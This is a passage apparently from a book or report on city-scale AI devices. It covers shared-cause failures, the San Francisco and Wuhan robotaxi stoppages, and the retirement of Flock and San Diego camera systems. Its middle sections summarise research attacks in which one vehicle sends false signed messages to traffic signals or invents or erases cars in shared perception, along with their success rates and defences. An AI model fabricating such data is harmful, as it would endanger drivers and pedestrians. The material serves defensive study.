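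A recall notice that comes four months after the repair protects nobody on the road, but it does create a public record of the fault, the affected vehicles and the date of the remedy. Waymo had reported that the last car received the school-bus correction on 17 November 2025, so NHTSA could see that most of the known incidents came later. To check their cameras in the same way, cities would need vendors to give them a dated notice of every model change.

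## How do failures spread when many devices interact?

A faulty update spreads because somebody sends it to the whole fleet. Failures can also spread between devices running the software their operators installed, in four main ways. Devices can fail together because they share something, such as a model or a power supply, which engineers call common-cause failure. One device can pass false data to others that rely on it. Systems that respond to each other can amplify a small disturbance. Many devices can also turn to the same backup at once, whether people or a server, and overload it.

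The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, which stopped robotaxis across the city, is the best-documented case. It involved all of these except false data.

### Voting cameras and shared causes

Suppose that three of the invented city's cameras watch the same junction and the signal system follows the majority. Each camera is wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two cameras err at once, and if their errors are independent, the chance of this is

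3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose that a fifth of each camera's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as low sun or a new kind of vehicle that their common model doesn't recognise. The three cameras then err together 1% of the time, and voting can't correct this. The other errors, about 4%, remain independent:

0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³) ≈ 1.5%

The majority is now wrong about twice as often as the first calculation suggests, and extra cameras barely help.

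| Cameras voting | Error rate if independent | Error rate if a fifth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

The last column cannot fall below 1%, however many cameras the city buys. Reducing the shared errors helps more than adding a fourth or fifth camera.

Average reliability figures don't show this kind of risk. If each of the 500 cameras has an independent 1% chance of being offline on a given day, about five are offline on a typical day, and more than 20 are offline on fewer than one day in a million. If all of them also use one mobile network that fails for one day a year, the average rises only to about six, but all 500 are offline on the day the network fails.

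A city can reduce shared causes of failure by buying from two vendors, using two mobile networks and fitting batteries. Each of these costs money, and two vendors mean two sets of patches and spare parts. Different models may also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same images. Still, the stickers that Wang and colleagues designed using public models rarely fooled real cars, which suggests that using different models gives some protection.

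Security measures can also create common causes of failure. If every camera needs new credentials from an attestation server each day, a two-day failure of that server locks out the whole fleet. The operator could make the credentials last a week, but then a thief could use a stolen camera's credentials for up to a week.

### False data from one node to another

In the Dutch case described earlier, traffic lights responded to fake radio requests. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies a system whose messages carry digital signatures. The system, I-SIG, had funding from the US Department of Transportation and uses the positions and speeds that equipped vehicles broadcast to plan green phases that minimise total delay. In earlier tests it had reduced delay by 26.6%.

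The researchers assumed the attacker controls the transmitter in one parked car, so its messages have genuine signatures but false contents. I-SIG tried to let every approaching vehicle through, so a false report of one late arrival could hold a light green for an empty road while real vehicles queued on other roads.

A different attack worked when only some vehicles had transmitters. In that case, I-SIG estimated the length of each queue from the last stopped vehicle that reported its position. A single false report of a stopped vehicle far from the junction made I-SIG add a long queue of vehicles that didn't exist.

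In simulations, one attacker made delays 23.4% longer than they would have been without I-SIG. The attack could also jam a whole approach to the junction, so that 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

A signature shows which transmitter sent a message, but not whether the message is true. The junction needs a second source to check it, such as a camera or a wire loop in the road that detects vehicles. It can also limit the effect of any vehicle whose messages it can't confirm. If such a vehicle can extend a green light by at most five seconds in a 90-second cycle, its false messages can waste up to about 6% of the cycle.

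Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect, so one car can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested attacks in which one participant sends invented data. The attacker could make the victim brake hard by adding a car that wasn't there, or erase a real car, which can lead to a collision. The attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulation, and the researchers also carried them out with real vehicles.

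In one defence, the vehicles also exchange maps showing which areas they can see are free or occupied. If one vehicle reports a car where another sees empty road, the system raises an alarm. In simulation, this detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

As with the weapons scanner, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. False alarms matter less here because the car can respond by ignoring the other vehicle's data and relying on its own sensors.

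*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a later defence, has each vehicle try its partners' data in different groups and keep a group whose combined result agrees with what its own sensors show. The method doesn't require knowing in advance how many partners are sending false data.

Both defences are weakest where sharing is most useful. If only the attacker can see behind the lorry, no honest vehicle can contradict it. A vehicle that rejects everything its own sensors can't confirm is safe from invented cars, but it will also ignore a true warning about a hidden pedestrian.

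### Systems that react to each other

Two systems that each work well alone can cause trouble together. Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose between two parallel roads every ten minutes, and every 100 extra cars on a road add a minute to the journey. At first 550 drivers take road A and 450 take road B, so A is a minute slower. A navigation app moves 60 drivers to the faster road for every minute of difference. The split becomes 490 to 510 in the next round and about 502 to 498 in the one after, and the roads stay nearly balanced.

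A second company launches an identical app. Both apps detect the same one-minute difference and each moves 60 drivers, so the split becomes 430 to 570. Road B is now 1.4 minutes slower, so together they move 168 drivers back, giving 598 to 402. The next round gives 363 to 637. The imbalance grows by 40% each time, although neither company has changed or broken anything, and tests of either app alone would have found no fault.

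Adaptive traffic lights could add another loop by giving more green time to the busier road, which then becomes faster and attracts more drivers. The usual remedy is to make each system react less strongly. If each app in the example moved 30 drivers instead of 60, the roads would balance again. Making that adjustment requires the companies to know about each other, and a city may be the only party that can see both.

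Feedback can also occur when devices physically block one another. Images from San Francisco showed some stopped robotaxis blocking others. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

### A help desk that falls behind

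Suppose that a robotaxi company's help desk can answer 30 requests a minute. Normally 20 arrive, and nobody waits long. One evening 40 a minute arrive, so the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes. In general, if a requests arrive and the desk clears c each minute, the wait after t minutes is

W = (a − c) × t / c

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals drop back to 20 a minute after half an hour, the desk needs another half hour to catch up.

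Waiting cars can make this worse by blocking traffic, which leads other cars to send requests. If every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the backlog after half an hour is about 700 instead of 300, and the wait is 23 minutes instead of 10.

Waiting time is a poor warning sign because it stays short until requests arrive faster than the desk can handle them, and then it climbs. An operator that watches the number of arriving requests sees the problem sooner. Sorting requests by urgency also helps, because a car that blocks an ambulance needs an answer before one parked at the kerb.

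A server can fall behind when many devices contact it at the same time. If a mobile network fails and recovers, 500 cameras may all reconnect in the same second, and any that get no answer will retry immediately. Designers usually prevent this by making each device wait a random time before it retries.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). This was nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights also went dark.

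Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for an answer. Waymo added this check as a precaution early in its service, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The most detailed record comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. They are Waymo (2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained, appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

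| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a robotaxi that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped robotaxi delays it by 40 minutes |
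| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews leave for a burning building; a robotaxi blocks one of the units |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear |

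Reports continued after the suspension because it stopped new trips but did not free the cars that were already stuck. Some cars also had to drive back to a depot, probably through more dark junctions.

The backup for emergency crews failed along with the backup for the cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. SFMTA also reports a similar failure on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

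### How many robotaxis stopped

Waymo reports that 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. Some of the stopped cars were waiting in ordinary traffic jams rather than at dark signals.

Two accounts of a city hearing in March 2026 confuse stops with vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is impossible if only 829 were there. KQED reports that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two, which matches the remaining 4% of stops. The city recorded emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents, so Waymo may not have known about all of them.

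City records list 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a robotaxi blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, but the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. SFMTA accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also says its count is far too low because staff put their other work ahead of paperwork.

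### Why the requests overwhelmed Waymo

The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly over the 11 hours. Even if every crossing had led to a request that took an employee one minute, 11 people could have kept up. Waymo told the March hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, but it is unclear how many work at the same time.

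The number of dark signals therefore doesn't explain the backlog by itself. The requests may have come in a short burst after 5 p.m., each may have taken several minutes, or traffic jams may have produced many more requests. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. The public can't settle this because, according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long cars had blocked traffic or how many operators the company has for each car.

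Waymo apologised at the hearing and has made several changes. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, the early sign in the help-desk example. They can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. The company has trained more people for the emergency hotline and now sorts problems by priority. It did not agree to feed the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

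Marking a blackout region reduces the load, but it does so by removing human checks when the streets are least orderly. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to proceed without that extra check. The record of 7,000 successful crossings supports his view, but it includes crossings that an employee had confirmed. Waymo hasn't published how often an employee told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, which would show how useful the check is.

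### The stoppages that followed

The blackout fix did not cover the next large stoppage in San Francisco, which had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, nearly 100,000 people came to watch fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge (Lautier, *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*). Around a dozen robotaxis got stuck in the traffic afterwards, and some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out (SlashGear, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, 2026).

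The traffic jam drained the cars' batteries, and the dead cars then lengthened the jam. No help desk could have stopped this feedback loop remotely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's employees and the fire department took several hours to reach the cars and clear them. Recovery crews face the same traffic as everyone else. Waymo had reduced its service near the waterfront and had a representative at the city's emergency centre that evening, so better communication alone was not enough.

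Floods have repeatedly interrupted Waymo's robotaxi service. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in six southern cities after storms, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). One car had stalled in Atlanta in water nearly up to its headlights. A month earlier, an empty car in San Antonio had driven into floodwater and ended up in a creek, which led to the recall described in the previous section. On 18 November, Waymo also paused service in San Francisco after cars stopped at flooded junctions and blocked them, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

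Floods also disrupt taxi fleets with human drivers, but the drivers judge the water differently, so some turn back sooner than others. Cars running the same software tend to behave the same way everywhere. Pausing the whole service is a sensible response, but everyone who relies on it then loses it at once.

The largest known stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars stopped and that police blamed a system failure. Nobody was hurt, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, and passengers waited for hours,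 according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

These cars stopped even though there was no blackout. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a fault in Baidu's cloud system. It also reports that one passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call, and customer service answered only after more than 20 phone calls. Neither Baidu nor the government has published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). If the fault was in the cloud, more than 100 cars with working sensors and engines stopped because they all depended on the same system.

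China then stopped issuing new permits for such vehicles to all companies, including those whose systems had not failed, and resumed gradually after an industry-wide review that ended in late June. Baidu's service in Wuhan was back by early August, after about four months. Its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running throughout April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A city with several robotaxi companies may therefore lose only part of its service when one company's system fails.

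### When more nodes make a system safer

Large fleets also have advantages. If one of 500 cameras breaks, the city loses 0.2% of its coverage, whereas a fault in a central traffic computer could affect every junction. Neighbouring cameras can also check each other. If 400 vehicles an hour leave one junction on a road with no side streets or parking, the next camera should count about 400. A camera that reports 300 is faulty, or someone has tampered with it. To hide a false count, an attacker would have to falsify the counts from neighbouring cameras too, and then from their neighbours.

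The defence against invented cars also depends on the number of honest vehicles nearby, because the more there are around a lorry, the more likely it is that one of them can see behind it. In San Francisco, the robotaxis handled dark traffic signals for about five hours before the requests overwhelmed the staff.

These advantages protect well against single failures and lone attackers. They weaken when the nodes share a cause of failure, as in the voting example, and they don't help much when every node depends on the same backup. In those cases, the most important factor is what each node does while it waits for help. A traffic signal with a timetable in its roadside cabinet can carry on without the server. A robotaxi that pulls over to the kerb before it asks for help causes little trouble even if the answer takes an hour. Smith suggests that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a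 human driver would not, shouldn't count as fully driverless under the industry's scale of automation.

A city can test this. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to make operators test them in exercises, on the road if the city requests it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University also want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail. A useful exercise would be to put 50 cars on closed streets, switch off the signals, leave every request unanswered for an hour, and then count how many cars are still blocking a lane.

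## What remains after a system is retired?

When a city retires a system, its parts stop at different times. San Diego ended its streetlight camera programme in September 2020, but the cameras were still recording a month later. Even after the last camera comes down, other people may hold copies of its images, and someone may have trained a model on them.

| What remains | Why it matters | What ends it |
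|---|---|---|
| Devices on poles | They may still record, and nobody patches them | Cutting the power, then removal |
| Stored images | Thieves can copy them | Deletion, or destroying the encryption key |
| Keys and accounts | They may still open the server | Revocation |
| Model files | Attackers can practise on them | Erasing every device that holds one |
| Copies held by others | The city's own deletion doesn't affect them | Deletion by each holder |
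| Models trained on the data | They keep what they learned | Retraining without the data, or deleting the model |
| Services that rely on the system | Staff lose a tool they use daily | A replacement that is ready before the switch-off |

### Secure disposal, step by step

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends a formal process for retiring edge AI devices that includes wiping, verification, documentation and the revocation of credentials. For the invented city's 500 cameras, it could have six steps:

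1. Staff list every camera, account, key and stored copy, including backups.
2. They set aside any footage that a court case needs.
3. The operator closes staff and vendor accounts and cancels the cameras' access to its servers. It leaves each camera one narrow credential for receiving the erase command, because a camera that can't connect can't receive the command either.
4. Each camera destroys its encryption key and sends a signed confirmation. The operator then cancels the last credential.
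5. Crews collect the cameras, and technicians try to read data from them.
6. The operator records each serial number, the method, the date, the test result and where the camera went.

The inventory is hard to complete because every list has gaps. Suppose the server lists 480 cameras, and a crew walking the streets finds 450, of which 432 are on the server's list. Together, the lists contain 480 + 450 − 432 = 498 cameras. The crew found 432 of the server's 480, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all cameras, the total is 450 / 0.9 = 500, so about two cameras are on neither list. The true number is higher if cameras missing from one list are more likely to be missing from the other, for example because the crew skipped streets where connections had long been dead. A forgotten camera keeps its old software and keys for as long as it remains installed.

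Step 4 relies on cryptographic erasure. The camera encrypts everything it stores with a random data key, and it keeps that key only in encrypted form. A second key, held inside a protected chip, can decrypt the data key. When the chip destroys the second key, nobody can recover the data key, so the images and the model file become unreadable. A thief can't guess a 256-bit key because it has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

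Overwriting storage is slower and less certain. At 100 megabytes a second, overwriting 64 gigabytes takes about 11 minutes. Flash memory also moves data around to spread wear, so old copies may survive where overwriting doesn't reach.

Technicians can test whether a camera was erased by storing a known file on it beforehand and looking for that file afterward. Testing a random sample can easily miss a few failures, as trial groups for updates can. The signed confirmations are a better first check, because the server can list every camera that didn't send one.

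### When key destruction fails

Destroying an encryption key doesn't protect the data from someone who has a copy of the key. The hackers who copied a Flock camera's storage found the key to its video clips in an unencrypted section, so erasing a protected chip would not have made those clips unreadable. Destroying the key also fails if the device never encrypted part of its storage, or if a backup server holds the same images under another key. In highly sensitive cases, the Canadian guidance recommends physically destroying the storage.

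For lost devices, the guidance recommends wiping them remotely as soon as possible and revoking their access immediately. A thief can block the wipe command by keeping a camera offline, but revocation still works because it happens on the server. A designer could also make the chip destroy its key after, say, 14 days without contact, but a long network failure would then erase working cameras too, and crews might have to visit them all. Equipment can also leave a city's control quietly, as when Flock devices turned up on second-hand marketplaces.

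### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego bought streetlight cameras that had no off switch. City officials had presented the lights in 2016 as an energy-saving project with General Electric. More than 3,000 of them received cameras and sensors, at a cost of about $10 million according to Cities Today. Police began to use the video, and the city council blocked the programme's funding in the summer of 2020.

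San Diego could not cut power to its streetlight cameras without putting out hundreds of streetlights, because the two shared a supply, Voice of San Diego reported that autumn. City staff instead had AT&T disconnect the cameras from the network, and the vendor, Ubicquia, removed the city's credentials. The cameras kept recording and deleted the footage after five days. Ubicquia's chief executive, Ian Aaron, wrote that the company could add a software switch, but that the units "were not designed for this originally". The city asked Ubicquia to stop storing footage altogether, but Aaron declined until the city paid for the previous year, which the proposed contract priced at $771,480.

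The risk to the public was probably small by then. The mayor's spokesman told Cities Today that no data could leave the streetlights, and a thief would have found only encrypted files. But only Ubicquia could decrypt the footage, so the city depended on the company it was in dispute with. If the city had controlled the keys, it could have made the stored footage unreadable without touching the power supply or settling the bill.

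San Diego was also dealing with a company it hadn't originally chosen, because GE Current had sold the streetlight platform to Ubicquia in May 2020, weeks before the city first asked for a shutdown. Such a sale keeps the servers running, but the new owner may have different priorities. After the city asked Ubicquia to turn everything off, the company at first kept the cameras available to police free of charge.

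If a vendor closes without a buyer, nobody signs new software or runs the servers. A camera that depends on the vendor's cloud then stops being useful but remains a powered computer with a network connection. The city can remove such devices or move them to a network with no route to the internet. It can run the devices itself only if it has the signing keys and the server software.

Contracts often settle what happens if a vendor is sold. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body in California, found in its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that Flock's proposed contract let the company transfer the agreement to any acquirer without the city's consent. The board pointed out that years of licence plate scans would also be transferred.

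According to California Insider, the old cameras never returned to service because switching them off had permanently disabled them. The police still wanted this kind of footage. Investigators had accessed it at least 392 times in about two years, although they marked 29% of those requests as "not helpful". *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego* (Wray, 2023) reports that in November 2023 the city approved 500 new streetlight cameras from the same vendor, this time with Flock's plate readers.

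### Plate readers that stayed up

Many more cities faced this problem in 2026. *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026) reports 149 that cancelled, rejected or deactivated the cameras between January and August. The 214 cities and counties are about 4% of the 6,000 communities that Flock says it serves.

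Flock Safety normally owns the cameras, so a city that ends its contract has to wait for the company to collect them. Flock's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) promise removal within a "commercially reasonable" time but don't specify a number of days.

Evanston, Illinois, switched off its 19 Flock cameras on 26 August 2025 and gave notice that the contract would end a month later, according to the city's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). A state audit had found that Flock gave US border officials access to Illinois data. Flock accepted the deactivation but rejected the termination as unfounded, leaving $145,500 in dispute, according to *City could be on the hook for $145,500* (2025), a summary by the campaign site Ban the Cams.

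In early September, Flock took down 15 of the cameras. Residents then saw cameras back in place, some different models or in slightly different spots, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. The city said these cameras were recording. It sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras with bin bags. Flock removed them in early 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras*.

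A later case in Grass Valley, California, suggests how a removed camera can be reinstalled unintentionally. Police took the cameras down themselves, but contractors serviced and replaced at least two of them. TechSpot reports that Flock said its systems had not finished processing the cancellation. A maintenance system receives no signal from either a removed camera or a broken one, so it sends a repair crew. In Dayton, Minnesota, a camera went back into service after the city had told Flock not to carry out any work orders, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*.

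Cities have tried several ways to stop the cameras while they wait. Plymouth, Minnesota, suspended user accounts the morning after the council's vote, then unplugged the cameras after the company had not replied for more than a week. Crews in Henrico County, Virginia, removed more than 120 cameras but left the poles for Flock, according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*. Dayton, Ohio, bagged all 72 of its fixed cameras to reassure residents, even though it said they were inactive (Fortune (2026)). Bagging a camera blocks its view but does not cut its power or erase its keys or any stored images.

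Some cities retired their systems more smoothly. Flock removed all 24 cameras in Redmond, Washington, after the council ended the contract in July 2026 (FOX 13 Seattle's *All Flock cameras removed in Redmond, WA*). In Flagstaff, Arizona, the cameras stopped recording right after the council's vote in December 2025, but removal had to wait for a roadside work permit, which arrived in late January (Flagscanner's *City of Flagstaff provides update on removal of Flock safety cameras*).

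The exit clause also matters. Midland, Texas, could leave its two-year contract at any time with 60 days' notice, and saved $225,500 by doing so, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Midland becomes latest Texas city to end Flock camera contract*. Berkeley's proposed contract let the city leave early only if Flock went out of business or failed to fix a material breach within 30 days. A buyer could also ask for a fixed removal date, the right to take cameras down at the vendor's expense after that date, and written confirmation that the vendor has closed every open work order.

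### Copies in other hands

When a city deletes its images, the copies that others made remain. In Lynnwood, Washington, a nationwide search setting was on for nine days in 2025, and out-of-state agencies searched the city's network more than 100,000 times, according to HeraldNet's *Lynnwood becomes one of the 1st in the state to terminate Flock* (2026). Most of these searches probably returned nothing from Lynnwood, since each one covers thousands of networks and the city had only 25 cameras. But any result an officer saved is now in another agency's files, under that agency's rules.

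The public may be able to get copies too. In February 2026, a judge ruled that plate images from Everett, also in Washington, were public records, and the city paused its 68 cameras because it feared having to release millions of images (HeraldNet's *Everett temporarily pauses Flock camera network* (2026)).

Some states limit how long agencies can keep routine license plate data. The limit is 21 days in Connecticut, Maine, Virginia and Washington, for example, and 180 days in Nebraska, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. Agencies can generally keep data from a continuing investigation for longer.

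The vendor may also keep rights to the data. Everett's contract lets Flock anonymise the city's data, train machine-learning models on it and use the result indefinitely (City of Everett). Flock's standard terms of February 2026 went further, giving it a perpetual licence to use the customer data itself to "support and improve" its products. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that Flock could keep using drivers' data after a town had left and lost its own access. Flock called the licence standard in the software industry and argued in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that improving a product for many customers can't stop whenever one contract ends.

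Flock's argument is reasonable for fault statistics but weaker for images. The Berkeley board considers even anonymised scans easy to trace back to people, because each records a time and place. In August 2026, Flock's chief legal officer announced new terms that clarify the company's duty to delete customer data after a contract ends. According to *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), the changes do not alter contracts that cities negotiated individually. The announcement doesn't mention models that Flock has already trained.

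### Orders to delete a model

Regulators sometimes require a company to delete its models as well as its data, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in its December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

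The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same. The FTC made a similar demand of the photo app Everalbum in 2021. The reasoning is that deleting only the photos would let a company keep what it gained from collecting them.

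Deleting the whole model is easy to justify if all the training data was obtained through the same wrongdoing. It is much harder to justify when a vendor has trained one model on footage from 100 cities and one of them withdraws, because the other 99 would lose a working product. The vendor would instead need to remove only that city's influence from the model.

### Why a model can't easily forget

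Training changes the same parameters repeatedly, and each change depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each city's value in turn. The values are 4 for city A, 8 for city B and 2 for city C, so the parameter goes to 2, then 5, then 3.5. City A's step was +2, so the vendor might try to remove city A's influence by subtracting 2, which gives 1.5. But without city A, the parameter would have gone to 4 and then to the correct value of 3.

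In this toy case, the vendor could calculate the right correction. In a real network, millions of parameters affect each other through many thousands of training steps, and nobody can trace one city's share exactly. The reliable method is to retrain from scratch without the city's data, which is expensive and may be impossible if the vendor has already deleted the other cities' images to meet their retention limits.

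Developers can prepare for the removal of a city's data before training. In one method, SISA training, they divide the data into separate groups, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. With ten groups of ten cities, removing one city means retraining one model on the other nine cities in its group, instead of retraining on all 99 remaining cities. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the images, so it may do worse on rare objects, and a roadside chip would have to run ten models. The vendor could train one small model to imitate the ten, but that model would have learned indirectly from the withdrawn city's data.

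Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. A city could check the result by comparing the model's confidence on its old training images and on new images from the same streets. If the model is clearly more confident on the old ones, some of their influence remains. Similar confidence doesn't prove the influence is gone, just as a backdoor that no longer responds in a test may still be there.

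A contract that forbids training on the city's footage avoids the problem. If the city allows training, a model bill of materials at least shows which model versions were trained on its data.

### The "AI debris" argument

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that a withdrawn AI system continues to affect the institution that used it, and that governance should treat withdrawal as a stage with its own duties. It divides these effects into six types and discusses two cases. One is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down some women's applications. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud.

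| Type of debris | What persists | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Harm that nobody has put right | About 26,000 Dutch families wrongly accused of fraud |
| Legitimacy | Public distrust | The Dutch cabinet's resignation in January 2021 |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody takes responsibility for | In 2021, fewer than half of recognised victims had received payments |
| Procedural | Routines that assume the system still runs | Inference from the Amazon case |
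| Capability | Lost human skills | Inference from Amazon, and general research on automation |
| Data | Wrong labels in records | No case |

Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how the Amazon tool affected later hiring. The Dutch evidence is solid, but it shows only that switching off a system doesn't compensate the people it harmed. That claim is narrower than the paper's, and it is also true of wrongful decisions made without AI. The parliamentary inquiry criticised the tax authority's conduct, so the algorithm can't account for all of the damage. Neither the Amazon case nor the Dutch case involves a city's devices.

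City cases provide some of the missing evidence. In Grass Valley, repair crews followed a routine that assumed the cameras were still in service. This resembles procedural debris, although the routine was the vendor's, not the city's. San Diego's return to streetlight cameras in 2023 is weak evidence of lost skills, because the police may have returned to them only because they found the video useful.

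Data debris would accumulate in the invented city, whose cameras wrongly flag 500 vehicles a day. If reviewers miss one in ten of those errors, 50 false offences enter the records daily, or about 18,000 a year. Removing the cameras would stop new errors but correct none of the old ones, and a later model trained on these records would learn the mistakes too. Frimpong's test for data debris is whether current records still contain the withdrawn system's classifications. A city could apply this test if it had recorded which entries came from the cameras.

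The paper also proposes a 13-step withdrawal procedure that includes archiving the system's outputs, auditing the records, offering redress and naming a responsible officer. It reports no trial of the procedure. The archiving step conflicts with secure disposal, since preserving every output of a plate reader would mean keeping the data that residents wanted deleted. A reasonable compromise is to keep the logs of searches, alerts and fines, which people need to challenge a decision, and destroy the remaining images.

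Frimpong accepts that few organisations will volunteer evidence of their own failures, and suggests that regulators or large buyers should require it, with some legal protection for honest reports. A city can impose such duties on its vendor through the purchase contract, but not on itself, and in the Dutch case the failures were a public authority's.

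## Who is accountable when many parties and devices are involved?

A city can't be relied on to discipline itself, so a court, an auditor, a journalist or a resident usually has to find out what went wrong. With a camera network, the people and software involved may belong to half a dozen organisations. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Who caused the harm? A party is a cause if the harm would not have happened without something it did or failed to do. One harm can have several causes.
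- Who is legally liable? The law decides who has to pay or face a penalty. An employer can be liable for its staff's mistakes, and a vendor can sometimes pass the cost to its customer by contract.
- Who has to explain the harm and correct it? This duty can fall on a body that did nothing wrong, if only that body has the records or the power to change the system.

On 6 August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a car with guns drawn because a Flock camera had linked it to a homicide in Milwaukee. FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person* reports that Milwaukee police no longer wanted the car, but their staff had not removed the alert. Milwaukee called this a personnel issue, while Brookfield's chief said the officers had acted consistently with the information they had. The cause is fairly clear, but neither force has explained how it will prevent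 a repeat.

### A misread plate in Gunnison

Shortly after midnight on 27 September 2026, a Flock camera in Gunnison, Colorado, sent a stolen-vehicle alert to a police officer's phone. The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), which draws on the police report and body camera video, reports that the officer then followed a mother driving two 15-year-olds home from a school bonfire. The car's plate differed from the one in the alert by one character. The officer wrote that the image was blurry and that the character looked like a K.

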